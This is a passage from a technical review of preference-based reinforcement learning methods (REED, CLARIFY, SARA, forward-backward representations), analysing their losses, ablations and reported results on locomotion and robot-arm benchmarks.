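$$v^\top f(s_{t+1}) \approx v^\top D\,z(s_t,a_t) = (D^\top v)^\top z(s_t,a_t).$$

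The reward layer can therefore express this value if its weights equal $D^\top v$. This only works because the predictor is linear. A deep predictor could compute the next state itself from a representation that encodes little about it, which is why Metcalf and colleagues keep the predictor simple.

Suppose one walker leans forward and corrects itself with a strong push, while another is already upright and barely moves. The states and actions differ, but both walkers end up upright. If that shared outcome is easy to decode from $z$, training on a label that favours the first walker also raises the predicted reward of the second.

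Predicting the next state doesn't show which outcomes people like, so the reward model has to learn that from the labels, as with the triplet loss. The task also doesn't guarantee a compact representation. The next state's encoding accounts for at most 20 of the 256 directions in the walker's $z$, and nothing forces the network to leave the rest empty.

REED adds a step to PEBBLE's loop just before each round of queries and leaves the rest unchanged. It trains the encoder on all the transitions collected so far, with 20 passes per round on the locomotion tasks, and then gives the reward model the updated weights. The representation has therefore been trained on new kinds of behaviour before the ensemble chooses which pairs to query. The preference loss also updates the encoder, so labels can restore a distinction that the dynamics task has blurred.

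### Two losses and a trivial solution

REED compares the predicted and actual next states after compressing both encodings further, to five numbers for the walker. Let $\hat u$ be the compressed prediction and $u$ the compressed encoding of the real next state. The distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{dist}} = -\cos\big(\hat u,\,\text{sg}(u)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The stop-gradient operation, $\text{sg}$, treats the target as a constant, so a training step moves the prediction towards the target, not the other way round.

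The contrastive loss asks the model to match predictions with the right next states in a batch:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat u,\text{sg}(u))/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\hat u_k,u)/T\big)}.$$

Here $\hat u_k$ runs over the predictions in the batch, and the temperature $T$ controls how much small differences in cosine similarity matter. Metcalf and colleagues set $T$ to 0.005. Their printed formula leaves the correct match out of the sum, but the version here includes it, as is usual, so that the fraction is a probability.

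The model can minimise the distillation loss without learning anything, a failure called representational collapse. If the encoder turns every state into the vector (1, 0) and the predictor always outputs (1, 0), every cosine is 1 and the loss is −1, its lowest possible value. The stopped gradient makes collapse less likely in practice, but a constant encoding still minimises the loss.

If $z$ becomes constant too, every step gets the same reward. Any two segments of equal length then have the same total reward, so the model predicts a preference probability of 0.5 regardless of the labels. The ensemble members also agree on every pair, so PEBBLE can no longer use disagreement to choose its queries.

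Collapse leads to a high contrastive loss. If the encoding is constant and there are four candidates, each candidate gets a probability of 1/4, for a loss of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. An encoder that tells the states apart can bring the loss close to zero.

In the experiments with joint angles and positions as input, distillation collapsed on both Meta-World tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the observations, whose average cosine with one another was 0.9. If a state (10, 1) changes to (10, 2) in one step, the cosine between them is already 0.995, so a model that predicts no change can barely reduce its loss by learning how the arm moves. The contrastive loss magnifies the difference. If the right candidate has a cosine of 1 and the wrong one 0.995, dividing the gap by 0.005 gives the right one a probability of about 0.72. The loss is still 0.33, which further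 training can reduce.

Metcalf and colleagues describe the collapse as a constant encoding that ignores the action. An earlier workshop paper, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), instead suggests that the model copied the current state. A model that copies the state learns no dynamics, but its reward layer can still distinguish (10, 1) from (10, 2), which is impossible with a constant encoding. Predicting several steps ahead might prevent copying, because the state has more time to change, but a constant encoding would still be a perfect solution.

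With camera images, the average cosine was only 0.7 and distillation didn't collapse. This fits the similarity explanation, although the image experiments also used different networks and settings. For instance, on most of the Meta-World image tasks, the model predicted five steps ahead because the scene changed slowly.

### Fifty labels against five hundred

Metcalf and colleagues compared REED with PEBBLE over ten runs per setting, using a perfect scripted teacher. The scores are mean normalised returns, averaged over all of training.

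| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 (printed as 0.31) |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | Collapsed | 0.65 |
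| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | Collapsed | 0.47 |

Two entries in the main table of Metcalf and colleagues' paper were probably swapped. For the quadruped with 50 labels, the table lists a score of 0.31 for contrastive REED, which would be worse than PEBBLE, and 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.12 for MRN. But the appendix and the workshop paper both give 0.83 and 0.12 for contrastive REED, and the abstract claims 83% of the performance obtained with the true reward.

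The gains with 50 labels are large. On the walker, REED tripled PEBBLE's score, a difference far greater than the variation between runs. The abstract's claim that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500 is only partly true. The quadruped did better with 50 labels under REED than with 500 under PEBBLE. The walker came close, at 0.66 against 0.74, but the cheetah reached only 0.70 against 0.86, and its better REED score with 200 labels was still only 0.77.

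Neither loss was consistently better in locomotion, and some of the comparisons are unreliable. For the walker with 1,000 labels, the means and standard deviations in the appendix are identical for both losses under all six kinds of scripted teacher, which suggests a copying error.

More labels usually narrowed the gap between REED and PEBBLE, as expected if enough labels can teach the reward model what it would otherwise learn from unlabelled transitions. On Button Press with 20,000 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.72 and contrastive REED 0.65. The quadruped was an exception. With 2,000 labels, both versions of REED scored 1.3 on it and PEBBLE scored 0.94.

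REED helped much less with Preference PPO, the on-policy method. It improved the quadruped's results but did little for the cheetah. With 200 labels, it lowered the walker's score from 0.93 to 0.78 with distillation and to 0.81 with the contrastive loss. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a lack of variety in the data, because an agent that learns slowly keeps recording similar transitions and the encoder overfits to them. This explains why REED might not help, but it hasn't been tested as an explanation for the walker's lower score.

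### Dynamics, or any extra training?

REED uses a different reward network, gives the encoder far more training data, and trains it to predict dynamics. Metcalf and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate the effects of these changes.

The first ablation kept the new network but dropped the dynamics task. On the walker with 250 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.59 and the new network alone scored 0.53. REED scored 0.80 with distillation and 0.85 with the contrastive loss. The pattern was similar on the quadruped with 500 labels, so the new network doesn't explain REED's gains in locomotion.

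On Meta-World it might explain them entirely:

| Task, 2,500 labels | PEBBLE | New network alone | Contrastive REED |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Button Press | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweep Into | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Across the two tasks and four label budgets, the new network alone beat contrastive REED in six of eight comparisons and tied in one. The runs varied too much to show that the dynamics task hurt performance, but they show no sign that it helped. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the new network doesn't meaningfully affect performance, which doesn't match these results.

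The second control replaced the dynamics task with another task that needs no labels. The model learned to give matching encodings to a camera image and a copy slightly altered by random cropping and small changes in colour. If any extra training on the buffer were enough, this control should have worked as well as REED. The table averages the scores over five budgets from 50 to 1,000 labels, again with ten runs per setting.

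| Task, from images | PEBBLE | Altered images | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Quadruped | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The altered-image control used the distillation loss, so distillation REED is the fairest comparison. On the walker, the control achieved about a third of REED's improvement over PEBBLE. With 50 labels, it didn't improve on PEBBLE at all, while REED tripled PEBBLE's score. This is good evidence that dynamics matter on that task. But the control achieved 60% of REED's improvement on the quadruped and nearly all of it on the cheetah, where every method scored badly. With 250 labels, it beat distillation REED on the cheetah by 0.14 to 0.07, although Metcalf and colleagues write that REED always did better.

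The altered-image task also leaves out the action, so it trains only the state encoder, whereas REED also trains the action encoder and the network that combines the two. Some of REED's advantage could come from training more of the reward model. A stricter control would train REED's whole network but pair each real state and action with a next state from elsewhere in the buffer. Another would predict the real next state without access to the action, to test whether the model benefits from learning what actions do or just from learning which states follow one another.

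A separate experiment gives better evidence that REED improves the reward itself. In normal training, the reward model and the agent are trained together, so a good score might come from a lucky interaction between them. Metcalf and colleagues therefore froze the reward models and trained new agents on them. The new agents did better with REED's rewards than with PEBBLE's. On the quadruped, with more than 200 labels, agents trained on REED's rewards learned faster than agents trained on the true reward.

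When labels were scarce, REED's predictions for the same transitions also changed less between updates. A steadier reward is easier for the agent to learn from, but steadiness is weak evidence of quality, since a collapsed model that gives every transition the same reward would be even steadier.

### At the edge of a cliff

REED assumes that actions with similar outcomes deserve similar rewards. This assumption can fail near the edge of a ledge. If the ledge ends at 100 centimetres, a robot could step to 99 centimetres and be safe, or step to 101 and begin to fall. An instant later, its position and speed would be almost the same in both cases.

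As with the action-distance loss, close representations limit how much the rewards can differ. If the two representations are 0.02 apart, the weight vector would need a length of at least 50 to make the rewards differ by 1 before the final function that limits them. Weights that large could also turn other small differences between representations into large changes in reward. The preference loss can move the two representations apart, but only if the teacher has compared behaviour on both sides of the edge.

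Predicting further ahead would help here, because the falling robot soon ends up far from the safe one. On the tasks with state vectors, Metcalf and colleagues found no real difference between predicting one step and several. That is weak evidence about cliffs, since their locomotion tasks reward speed and posture, which mostly change gradually.

Kang and colleagues' example of a car that hits a pedestrian favours REED over methods that compare inputs. The two drives look alike just before the collision, but the next states differ if they record what happened to the pedestrian. Training a model to predict those states can therefore teach it to distinguish the actions that led to them.

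Learning to predict transitions doesn't help when the difference in value has nothing to do with how things move. For example, a robot arm can hand someone a knife with the handle or the blade towards them. The arm follows the same path, and the dynamics are nearly identical apart from the knife's orientation, which might be one small number in a long state vector. Representing that number well does little to reduce the distillation loss. It does more to reduce the contrastive loss if the batch contains both kinds of handover, but orientation is only one of many details that distinguish next states.

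In either case, the model may need extra labels where a mistake is most serious, and PEBBLE's queries may not find those places. If all three reward models have learned representations that barely distinguish states on either side of the cliff's edge, they can make the same wrong prediction, and PEBBLE is unlikely to ask the teacher about a pair they agree on. REED's published experiments don't test this. A simple test would be to put a cliff in a small navigation task and count how many labels PEBBLE needs, with and without REED, before the agent stops walking off it.

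## How do contrastive and margin losses arrange trajectories by preference?

REED's contrastive loss groups transitions by what happens next, regardless of which outcomes people prefer. Other methods use contrastive losses to group segments by preference. An encoder $f$ maps each segment $\sigma$ to one vector, $z=f(\sigma)$, called its embedding. Training moves the embeddings of preferred segments towards one region and those of rejected segments towards another.

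Unlike Verma and colleagues' step-by-step comparison of rewards, an encoder that takes in the whole clip can give the same vector to two clips of the same gait that start half a stride apart. It can also represent features that can't be seen in any single state, such as a limp.

OPPO, a 2023 method for offline datasets, is an early example. It trains a policy that takes an embedding as an extra input and imitates the trajectory which that embedding encodes. It then uses the preference labels to find one embedding that is close to preferred segments and far from rejected ones. The agent acts by running the policy with that embedding, so OPPO has no reward model. Of three later methods for offline datasets, one uses embeddings to choose questions, one to derive the reward, and one to choose a policy.

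### The two losses on the same example

Both losses compare an anchor $z$ with a positive example $z^+$ and one or more negative examples $z^-$. On embeddings, with a margin $m$, the triplet margin loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; \lVert z-z^+\rVert - \lVert z-z^-\rVert + m\big).$$

The alternative comes from SimCLR, a 2020 method for images in which the matching items are two altered copies of one photograph. With preferences, the labels decide what matches:

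$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{SimCLR}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(z,z^+)/T\big)}{\exp\big(\cos(z,z^+)/T\big)+\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(z,z^-_j)/T\big)}.$$

Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the margin and the temperature $T$ are both 1, the positive is 0.2 from the anchor, and two negatives are 1.4 and 1.8 from it. The triplet loss is zero for both negatives, because 0.2 − 1.4 + 1 and 0.2 − 1.8 + 1 are negative. The SimCLR loss is 0.46, and its gradient pushes the nearer negative away almost twice as hard as the farther one. The last row of the table shows the result if the nearer negative moves to a distance of 0.8.

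| Negative | Cosine with anchor | Triplet gradient | SimCLR gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At distance 1.8 | −0.62 | 0 | 0.13 |
| At distance 1.4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Moved in to 0.8 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.38 |

The triplet gradient is taken with respect to distance and the SimCLR gradient with respect to cosine similarity, so values can be compared only within a column. The triplet gradient becomes zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin. SimCLR continues to push negatives away, most strongly those that are easiest to confuse with the positive.

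That persistence can be a drawback. Even with a single negative, SimCLR's loss at this temperature falls only to 0.13, when the positive coincides with the anchor and the negative points the opposite way. Training therefore tends to squeeze all the preferred segments together, the good with the excellent. A margin loss does not push such segments together once the preferred and non-preferred groups are far enough apart.

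With one negative, the SimCLR loss also has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, but $\Delta$ is the difference between the two cosine similarities divided by $T$ instead of the difference between two summed rewards.

Two problems arise whichever loss is used on segments. First, if the anchors are segments, nothing indicates which group is better, as with Verma and colleagues' loss. Second, a preferred segment isn't necessarily a good one. If an algorithm draws two pairs of segments at random, there is a one-in-three chance that both segments in one pair are better than both in the other. The loser of the better pair is then better than the winner of the worse pair, but a loss that groups winners with winners puts the better segment with the losers and the worse one with the winners.

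Over many random pairs, these errors average out. A segment better than 70% of the others wins about 70% of its comparisons, so better segments are among the winners more often. This argument is weaker if the algorithm chooses pairs selectively, because a decent segment compared only with excellent ones always loses.

### CLARIFY and questions people can answer

People often can't choose between two similar clips. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses an embedding to avoid asking about such pairs. Its encoder, a bidirectional transformer, turns a trajectory into a vector. A decoder predicts the agent's action from this vector and a state. The prediction error trains both networks on the whole offline dataset, with no labels. A second loss term, which also needs no labels, limits the length of the vectors. Mu and colleagues want lengths near 1, but their printed formula, $\max(\lVert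 z\rVert,1)$, penalises only lengths above 1.

Two further losses need the teacher. The ambiguity loss pushes apart the segments in pairs where the teacher had a clear preference and pulls together those in pairs the teacher skipped:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{amb}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{clear}}\lVert z_0-z_1\rVert + \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\lVert z_0-z_1\rVert.$$

This loss ignores which segment won. The quadrilateral loss uses that information by combining two clear comparisons, with winners $z^+$ and $z^{+\prime}$ and losers $z^-$ and $z^{-\prime}$:

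$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{quad}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z^+-z^{-\prime}\rVert+\lVert z^{+\prime}-z^-\rVert-\lVert z^+-z^{+\prime}\rVert-\lVert z^--z^{-\prime}\rVert\big].$$

Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with winners at 0.8 and 0.5 and their respective losers at 0.2 and 0.1. The distances from each winner to the other pair's loser are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1.0. The two winners are 0.3 apart and the two losers are 0.1 apart, which adds up to 0.4, so the loss is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. The average of the expression in brackets over independent comparisons is the energy distance between the winners and the losers, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

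This loss uses pairs of comparisons, and 1,000 labelled comparisons form almost 500,000 pairs. The pairing adds no new labels, but Mu and colleagues expect the extra combinations to reduce overfitting. In a small test, they placed 1,000 points at random in a plane and assigned each a value between 0 and 1. After training with the quadrilateral loss, the points were arranged in a smooth progression from high values to low ones, as expected from the averaging argument.

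Mu and colleagues also offer a proof that minimising the ambiguity loss puts every clear pair further apart than every skipped pair. The proof assumes that the encoder can always move one clear pair apart and one skipped pair closer together without affecting the other pairs. An encoder that flexible could keep lowering the loss forever by moving the clear pairs further apart, so the loss would have no minimum. The limit on vector length prevents this in practice, but the proof doesn't include that limit.

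To choose questions, CLARIFY sorts past comparisons by the distance between the two embeddings and calculates the share with clear answers at each distance. It then draws more candidate pairs from distances where that share is high. For example, if three distances were equally common and 80%, 60% and 40% of their answers were clear, CLARIFY's formula would draw about 70%, 25% and 5% of its candidates from them. This would raise the expected share of clear answers from 60% to 73%. From these candidates, CLARIFY chooses the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.

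CLARIFY trains an ordinary reward model on only the clear preferences. The unlabelled trajectories shape the encoder but affect the reward model only through the choice of questions. CLARIFY therefore doesn't need to assume that similar behaviour deserves similar reward, and a wrong embedding wastes questions without adding false labels.

### Skipped questions and human labels

Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY with a scripted teacher that skips a pair when the two segments' returns are too close. The table shows results for the more lenient of their two skipping rules, averaged over six runs. The query budget was 1,000 for the robot-arm tasks, 500 for the cheetah and 200 for the walker. Like CLARIFY, OPRL selects pairs by ensemble disagreement, but it has no embedding.

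| Task | True reward | OPPO | OPRL | CLARIFY |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Box Close | 94.9% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 29.4% |
| Dial Turn | 76.5% | 13.1% | 57.3% | 77.5% |
| Drawer Open | 98.6% | 11.7% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Handle Pull Side | 99.3% | 0.6% | 83.9% | 95.0% |
| Hammer | 72.0% | 2.8% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| Peg Insert Side | 88.4% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| Sweep Into | 79.4% | 15.6% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
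| Cheetah (return) | 607 | 346 | 532 | 617 |
| Walker (return) | 830 | 311 | 646 | 796 |

CLARIFY had the highest average of the six preference-based methods in all nine tasks under the looser skipping rule, and in eight under the stricter one. Some of its leads were small, and on Box Close, Hammer and Peg Insert Side it was far behind the agent trained on the true reward. OPPO did badly throughout. Several of its scores are identical to two decimal places under both rules, so either the labels made no difference to it or someone copied the entries.

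CLARIFY asked clearer questions than OPRL. The scripted teacher answered 76% of CLARIFY's questions and 32% of OPRL's on Dial Turn, and 63% and 13% on Hammer. If skipped questions count towards the budget, as Mu and colleagues' algorithm suggests, CLARIFY's reward model simply had more labels to learn from. But clearer questions did not always lead to better policies. A plain reward model without OPRL's selection rule got answers to 47% of its questions on Dial Turn and 50% on Hammer, yet its policies did much worse than OPRL's. Choosing only the distances where earlier questions had been clearest also cut success from 78% to 61% on Dial Turn and from 68% to 49% on Sweep Into. Mu and colleagues suspect that those questions were too alike.

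In a separate experiment, people labelled 100 pairs per run on the walker task, with three runs per method. They gave a preference on 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and 53% of OPRL's, and their answers agreed with the true reward 87% and 67% of the time, respectively. The final returns were 421 for CLARIFY and 266 for OPRL. Clearer questions may therefore also reduce labelling mistakes, which an experiment with an error-free scripted teacher can't show. However, the labellers were the authors, who knew the tasks and what they hoped to find, and with only three runs per method, chance could explain much of the difference.

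### SARA and the preferred set

A reward can also be computed directly from the embedding. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, propose SARA, which rewards behaviour for resembling what people preferred. SARA first splits the labelled pairs into a set of preferred segments and a set of rejected ones, placing both segments from a tie in both sets.

SARA uses one transformer to turn each segment into a vector. It then randomly splits the preferred set and the rejected set in two, and a second transformer turns each half into a single vector. Each training step therefore produces two vectors for preferred behaviour and two for rejected behaviour. The SimCLR loss pulls vectors from the same set together and pushes the preferred vectors away from the rejected ones. SARA splits the sets again in each pass through the data, which keeps the encoder from relying on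 particular combinations of segments.

After training, SARA freezes the encoder and feeds it all the preferred segments at once, which gives one vector $z_p^*$. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \cos\big(f(\sigma_{\le t}),\,z_p^*\big),$$

where $\sigma_{\le t}$ is the trajectory up to that step. The use of $z_p^*$ settles the direction that the contrastive loss leaves open.

Only the labelled segments train SARA's encoder. The frozen encoder then assigns rewards to the unlabelled trajectories, and an offline algorithm trains the policy on those trajectories. SARA therefore uses unlabelled data to learn the reward no more than PEBBLE does.

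SARA's advantage should appear when labels are wrong. An ordinary reward model changes most when a label contradicts its prediction, so mistakes affect it strongly. In SARA, a mistake only puts two segments into the wrong sets. If $z_p^*$ were a simple average, flipping 20% of the labels would shrink the difference between the two sets' averages to 60% of its original size, and flipping 40% would shrink it to 20%, without changing its direction. With unlimited data, random flips at these rates wouldn't reverse an ordinary reward model's rankings either, but with only the 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs in these experiments, a flexible network can memorise the wrong labels.

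Rajaram and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the clear labels in six datasets and ran each method eight times. Averaging their normalised scores over the six datasets gives:

| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | The same with filtering | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

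Preference Transformer is a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and its filtered version drops the labels the model fits worst. DPPO trains a policy directly on predicted preferences. SARA beat Preference Transformer on three of the six datasets when labels were clean or 10% were flipped, and on five when 20% or 40% were flipped. Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's overall advantage over each rival is significant at $p<0.01$. However, their test treats the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate as independent, although each dataset appears four times, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

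A bigger concern is that all six datasets come from D4RL, where agents can do well even with wrong rewards. Li and colleagues described this as a survival instinct. Mu and colleagues avoided D4RL for this reason, as did *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). SARA's results show signs of this problem. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 76.2, less than SARA's agents with clean labels. On one hopper dataset, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.09 with the true reward, yet its agents scored 90, compared with 81 for agents trained on the true reward.

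Correlation with the true reward tests the learned rewards more directly, and SARA had the highest average correlation on every dataset at every error rate. On one walker dataset, SARA's correlation was 0.84 with clean labels and 0.81 with 20% of them flipped, while Preference Transformer's fell from 0.50 to 0.11. On the harder of two kitchen tasks, SARA's correlation was close to zero even with clean labels.

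To test whether encoding sets matters, Rajaram and colleagues replaced set encoding with contrastive learning on individual segments, followed by a Bradley–Terry reward model. With 20% of labels flipped, this change lowered the score from 83 to 64 on one hopper dataset and from 76 to 57 on one walker dataset. It made little difference on the two datasets that include expert behaviour. Because both the encoder and the source of the reward changed, it's unclear which caused the drops. Splitting each set into 16 parts instead of two, which changes only the encoder, lowered the hopper score from 85 to 77 with clean labels. This modestly supports the idea that larger sets help.

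Basing the reward on similarity to $z_p^*$ also limits what it can express. If most preferred clips show a walker moving at a moderate speed, a much faster walk may lie further from $z_p^*$ than a typical one and so receive a lower reward, even if people would prefer it. A Bradley–Terry reward has no such target, so it can keep rising with speed. SARA gives up some of this ability to rank good behaviour in exchange for stability.

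### Forward-backward representations

Yang and colleagues use unlabelled data far more heavily. Before using any preferences, their method learns where different actions lead in the long run. It builds on the successor measure, the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits discounted. The same visit counts can be used to value actions under different rewards. Suppose that, under a certain policy, one action leads to 6 discounted visits to upright states and 4 to stooped ones, and another leads to 3 and 7. If being upright earns 1 and being stooped earns 0, the actions are worth 6 and 3. If the rewards are swapped, they are worth 4 and 7.

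Storing a count for every pair of states would be impossible, so two networks approximate it. The forward network $F$ encodes a state and action, and the backward network $B$ encodes the state that the agent may visit later. Apart from a factor for how common that state is in the data, the expected number of visits is $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$. The vector $z$ describes the task. It has to be an input to $F$ because different tasks call for different policies, which visit different states. For a reward function $r$,

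$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big],\qquad Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is here the offline dataset. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q$, so changing $z$ changes the behaviour.

Unlabelled transitions are enough to train both networks. The visits expected from one step must equal the next visit plus the discounted visits expected after it, and the loss penalises any mismatch. Another term in the loss keeps the components of $B$ distinct from one another. Training uses random values of $z$ to prepare the networks for many possible tasks.

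Preferences then have to select a task. Write $B(\sigma)$ for the average of $B(s)$ over a segment. The method looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{pref}}(z) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp\big(z^\top B(\sigma^+)\big)}{\exp\big(z^\top B(\sigma^+)\big)+\exp\big(z^\top B(\sigma^-)\big)}\right].$$

The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss for a linear reward, $z^\top B(s)$, on top of an encoder $B$, with $z$ as the final-layer weights. Fitting $z$ therefore amounts to learning a reward model, although Yang and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid learning one and describe it as SimCLR with $z$ as the anchor. With $B$ frozen, the labels have to determine only the 50 or 100 entries of $z$, depending on the task. If the norm of $z$ is unconstrained, the problem is also convex, so it has no poor local minima.

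In the simpler version, $F$, $B$ and the policy train only on unlabelled transitions, and $z$ trains only on labelled pairs. In the full version, training continues after the labels are available. $B$ then learns from both the transitions and the preferences, while $F$ still learns only from transitions, now with the current $z$ as its task.

The method assumes that the person's reward is close to a linear function of $B$. Yang and colleagues checked this by fitting the true rewards of 16 tasks to the frozen features, and report very small errors. This check is too easy to pass on tasks with rare rewards. The smallest error, 0.0004, was for a navigation task where trajectories in the data almost never reach the goal, so predicting zero everywhere would probably do nearly as well. The full method earned a return of 6 on that task, its worst result.

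### Mostly the pre-training?

The main comparison used 2,000 scripted labels on 200-step segments, and 5 million transitions per robot that a novelty-seeking agent had collected. The table gives returns averaged over five runs and four tasks in each domain. The cheetah averages are recalculated from the individual task results, because two of the printed averages don't match them. "Separate reward model" is a control that combines the forward-backward networks with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

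| Domain | OPPO | CLARIFY | Best of five earlier methods | Simple version | Separate reward model | Full version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheetah | 251 | 272 | 313 | 424 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 247 | 249 | 254 | 533 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 569 | 603 | 631 | 663 | 714 | 847 |
| Navigation | 24 | 318 | 337 | 69 | not reported | 571 |

The full version did best in every domain. On the cheetah and the walker, the version with a separate reward model already achieved most of the gain, so that gain probably came from the pre-trained networks and the way they train a policy, not from the contrastive loss. On the quadruped, the contrastive version added more than the switch to the new networks. The control also followed a different training schedule, so the exact split is uncertain.

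CLARIFY came slightly behind OPRL in all four domains, unlike in Mu and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' teacher left few unclear pairs for CLARIFY to avoid, which removed its main advantage. They set the threshold for a tie at a tenth or less of the skipping threshold in the earlier tests, and used no ties for navigation.

Yang and colleagues also used human labels. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, their method scored 70 with one dataset and 89 with another, while DPPO scored 76 and 75. But by their own count, 60% and 55% of the human labels contradicted the true reward. Since most of the labels were wrong, the good scores must depend heavily on the recorded behaviour or the pre-training, so they are weak evidence of how well either method learns from preferences.

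### SimCLR against a margin of 1

Yang and colleagues make the most direct comparison of the two losses in the same paper. They kept the forward-backward networks and replaced the SimCLR loss with a triplet margin loss, using Euclidean distance and a margin of 1.0. For ties, they added a second triplet loss with no margin. Each entry averages results from four tasks, with five runs per task.

| Domain | Margin loss | SimCLR loss |
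|---|---:|---:|
| Cheetah | 587 | 622 |
| Walker | 716 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 754 | 847 |

SimCLR did better than the margin loss in all three domains and on 11 of the 12 tasks. The exception was Walker Run, where the margin loss scored 511 and SimCLR scored 504. A few tasks account for much of the difference. SimCLR led by 113 points on Cheetah Walk, but by less than 2 on two of the other cheetah tasks.

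On some tasks, results varied much more across runs with the margin loss than with SimCLR. The margin loss had a standard deviation of 98 on Walker Walk, against 4 for SimCLR, and 95 on Quadruped Walk, against 9. But SimCLR varied more on five of the 12 tasks, most clearly on Cheetah Run, where its standard deviation was 75, against 10 for the margin loss.

This is reasonable evidence for choosing SimCLR with forward-backward networks and these settings. It doesn't show that margin losses are worse in general, because a margin's effect depends on the scale of the embeddings. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so a margin of 1.0 is half the largest possible distance. Yang and colleagues' algorithm gives the walker's task vector a length of 10. If the segment embeddings have a similar length, the same margin is only about 5% of the largest distance, and the loss falls to zero much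 sooner. SimCLR avoids this problem because it uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on length.

The weight on the preference loss also affects the scores. Yang and colleagues set it to 100 because that worked best with SimCLR. Lowering it to 10 cut SimCLR's score on Walker Walk from 962 to 888. That 74-point drop is more than half the size of SimCLR's lead over the margin loss on the same task. The margin loss might close some of the gap if the weight were tuned for it.

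The result also doesn't carry over directly to OPPO or CLARIFY, whose encoders learn from recorded actions rather than future visits. The losses in CLARIFY's paper have no margin at which they become zero, although Yang and colleagues present their margin loss as following CLARIFY's design. A fairer test would tune the margin and the loss weight separately for each encoder, with the margin set as a fraction of the typical distance between embeddings.

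## How can a few labels cover a large fixed dataset?

CLARIFY and SARA both learn from a fixed offline dataset. The usual offline pipeline first fits a reward model to a few labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then uses that model to assign a reward to every transition in the dataset. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the transitions and their predicted rewards.

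In PEBBLE, the policy learns to do more of what the reward model overrates, so the teacher may see this behaviour and correct the model with a new label. In offline training, the policy never acts, so nobody sees what it has learned until someone runs it. Extra labels on the fixed dataset help only if it contains the behaviour that the reward model misjudges.

### What the labels have to cover

Offline learning therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the data cover what a good policy would do. When the data contain true rewards, the standard measure takes each state and action, divides how often the good policy reaches that state and takes that action by how often the pair appears in the data, and keeps the largest ratio. If the good policy relies on a state and action that never appear in the data, the ratio is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy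 that collected the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this result to a 2021 paper by Rashidinejad and colleagues.

Preferences need a different measure, because a label shows only the difference between two trajectories. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define one. Let $r^*$ be the person's true reward for a whole trajectory and $r$ any candidate that the learner might choose instead. The candidate's error on a pair of trajectories is

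$$e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1) = \big[r^*(\tau^0)-r^*(\tau^1)\big]-\big[r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big].$$

The labelled pairs come from distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. Let $\pi$ be the policy we hope to match and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ a reference distribution, usually $\mu_1$. The coverage coefficient is

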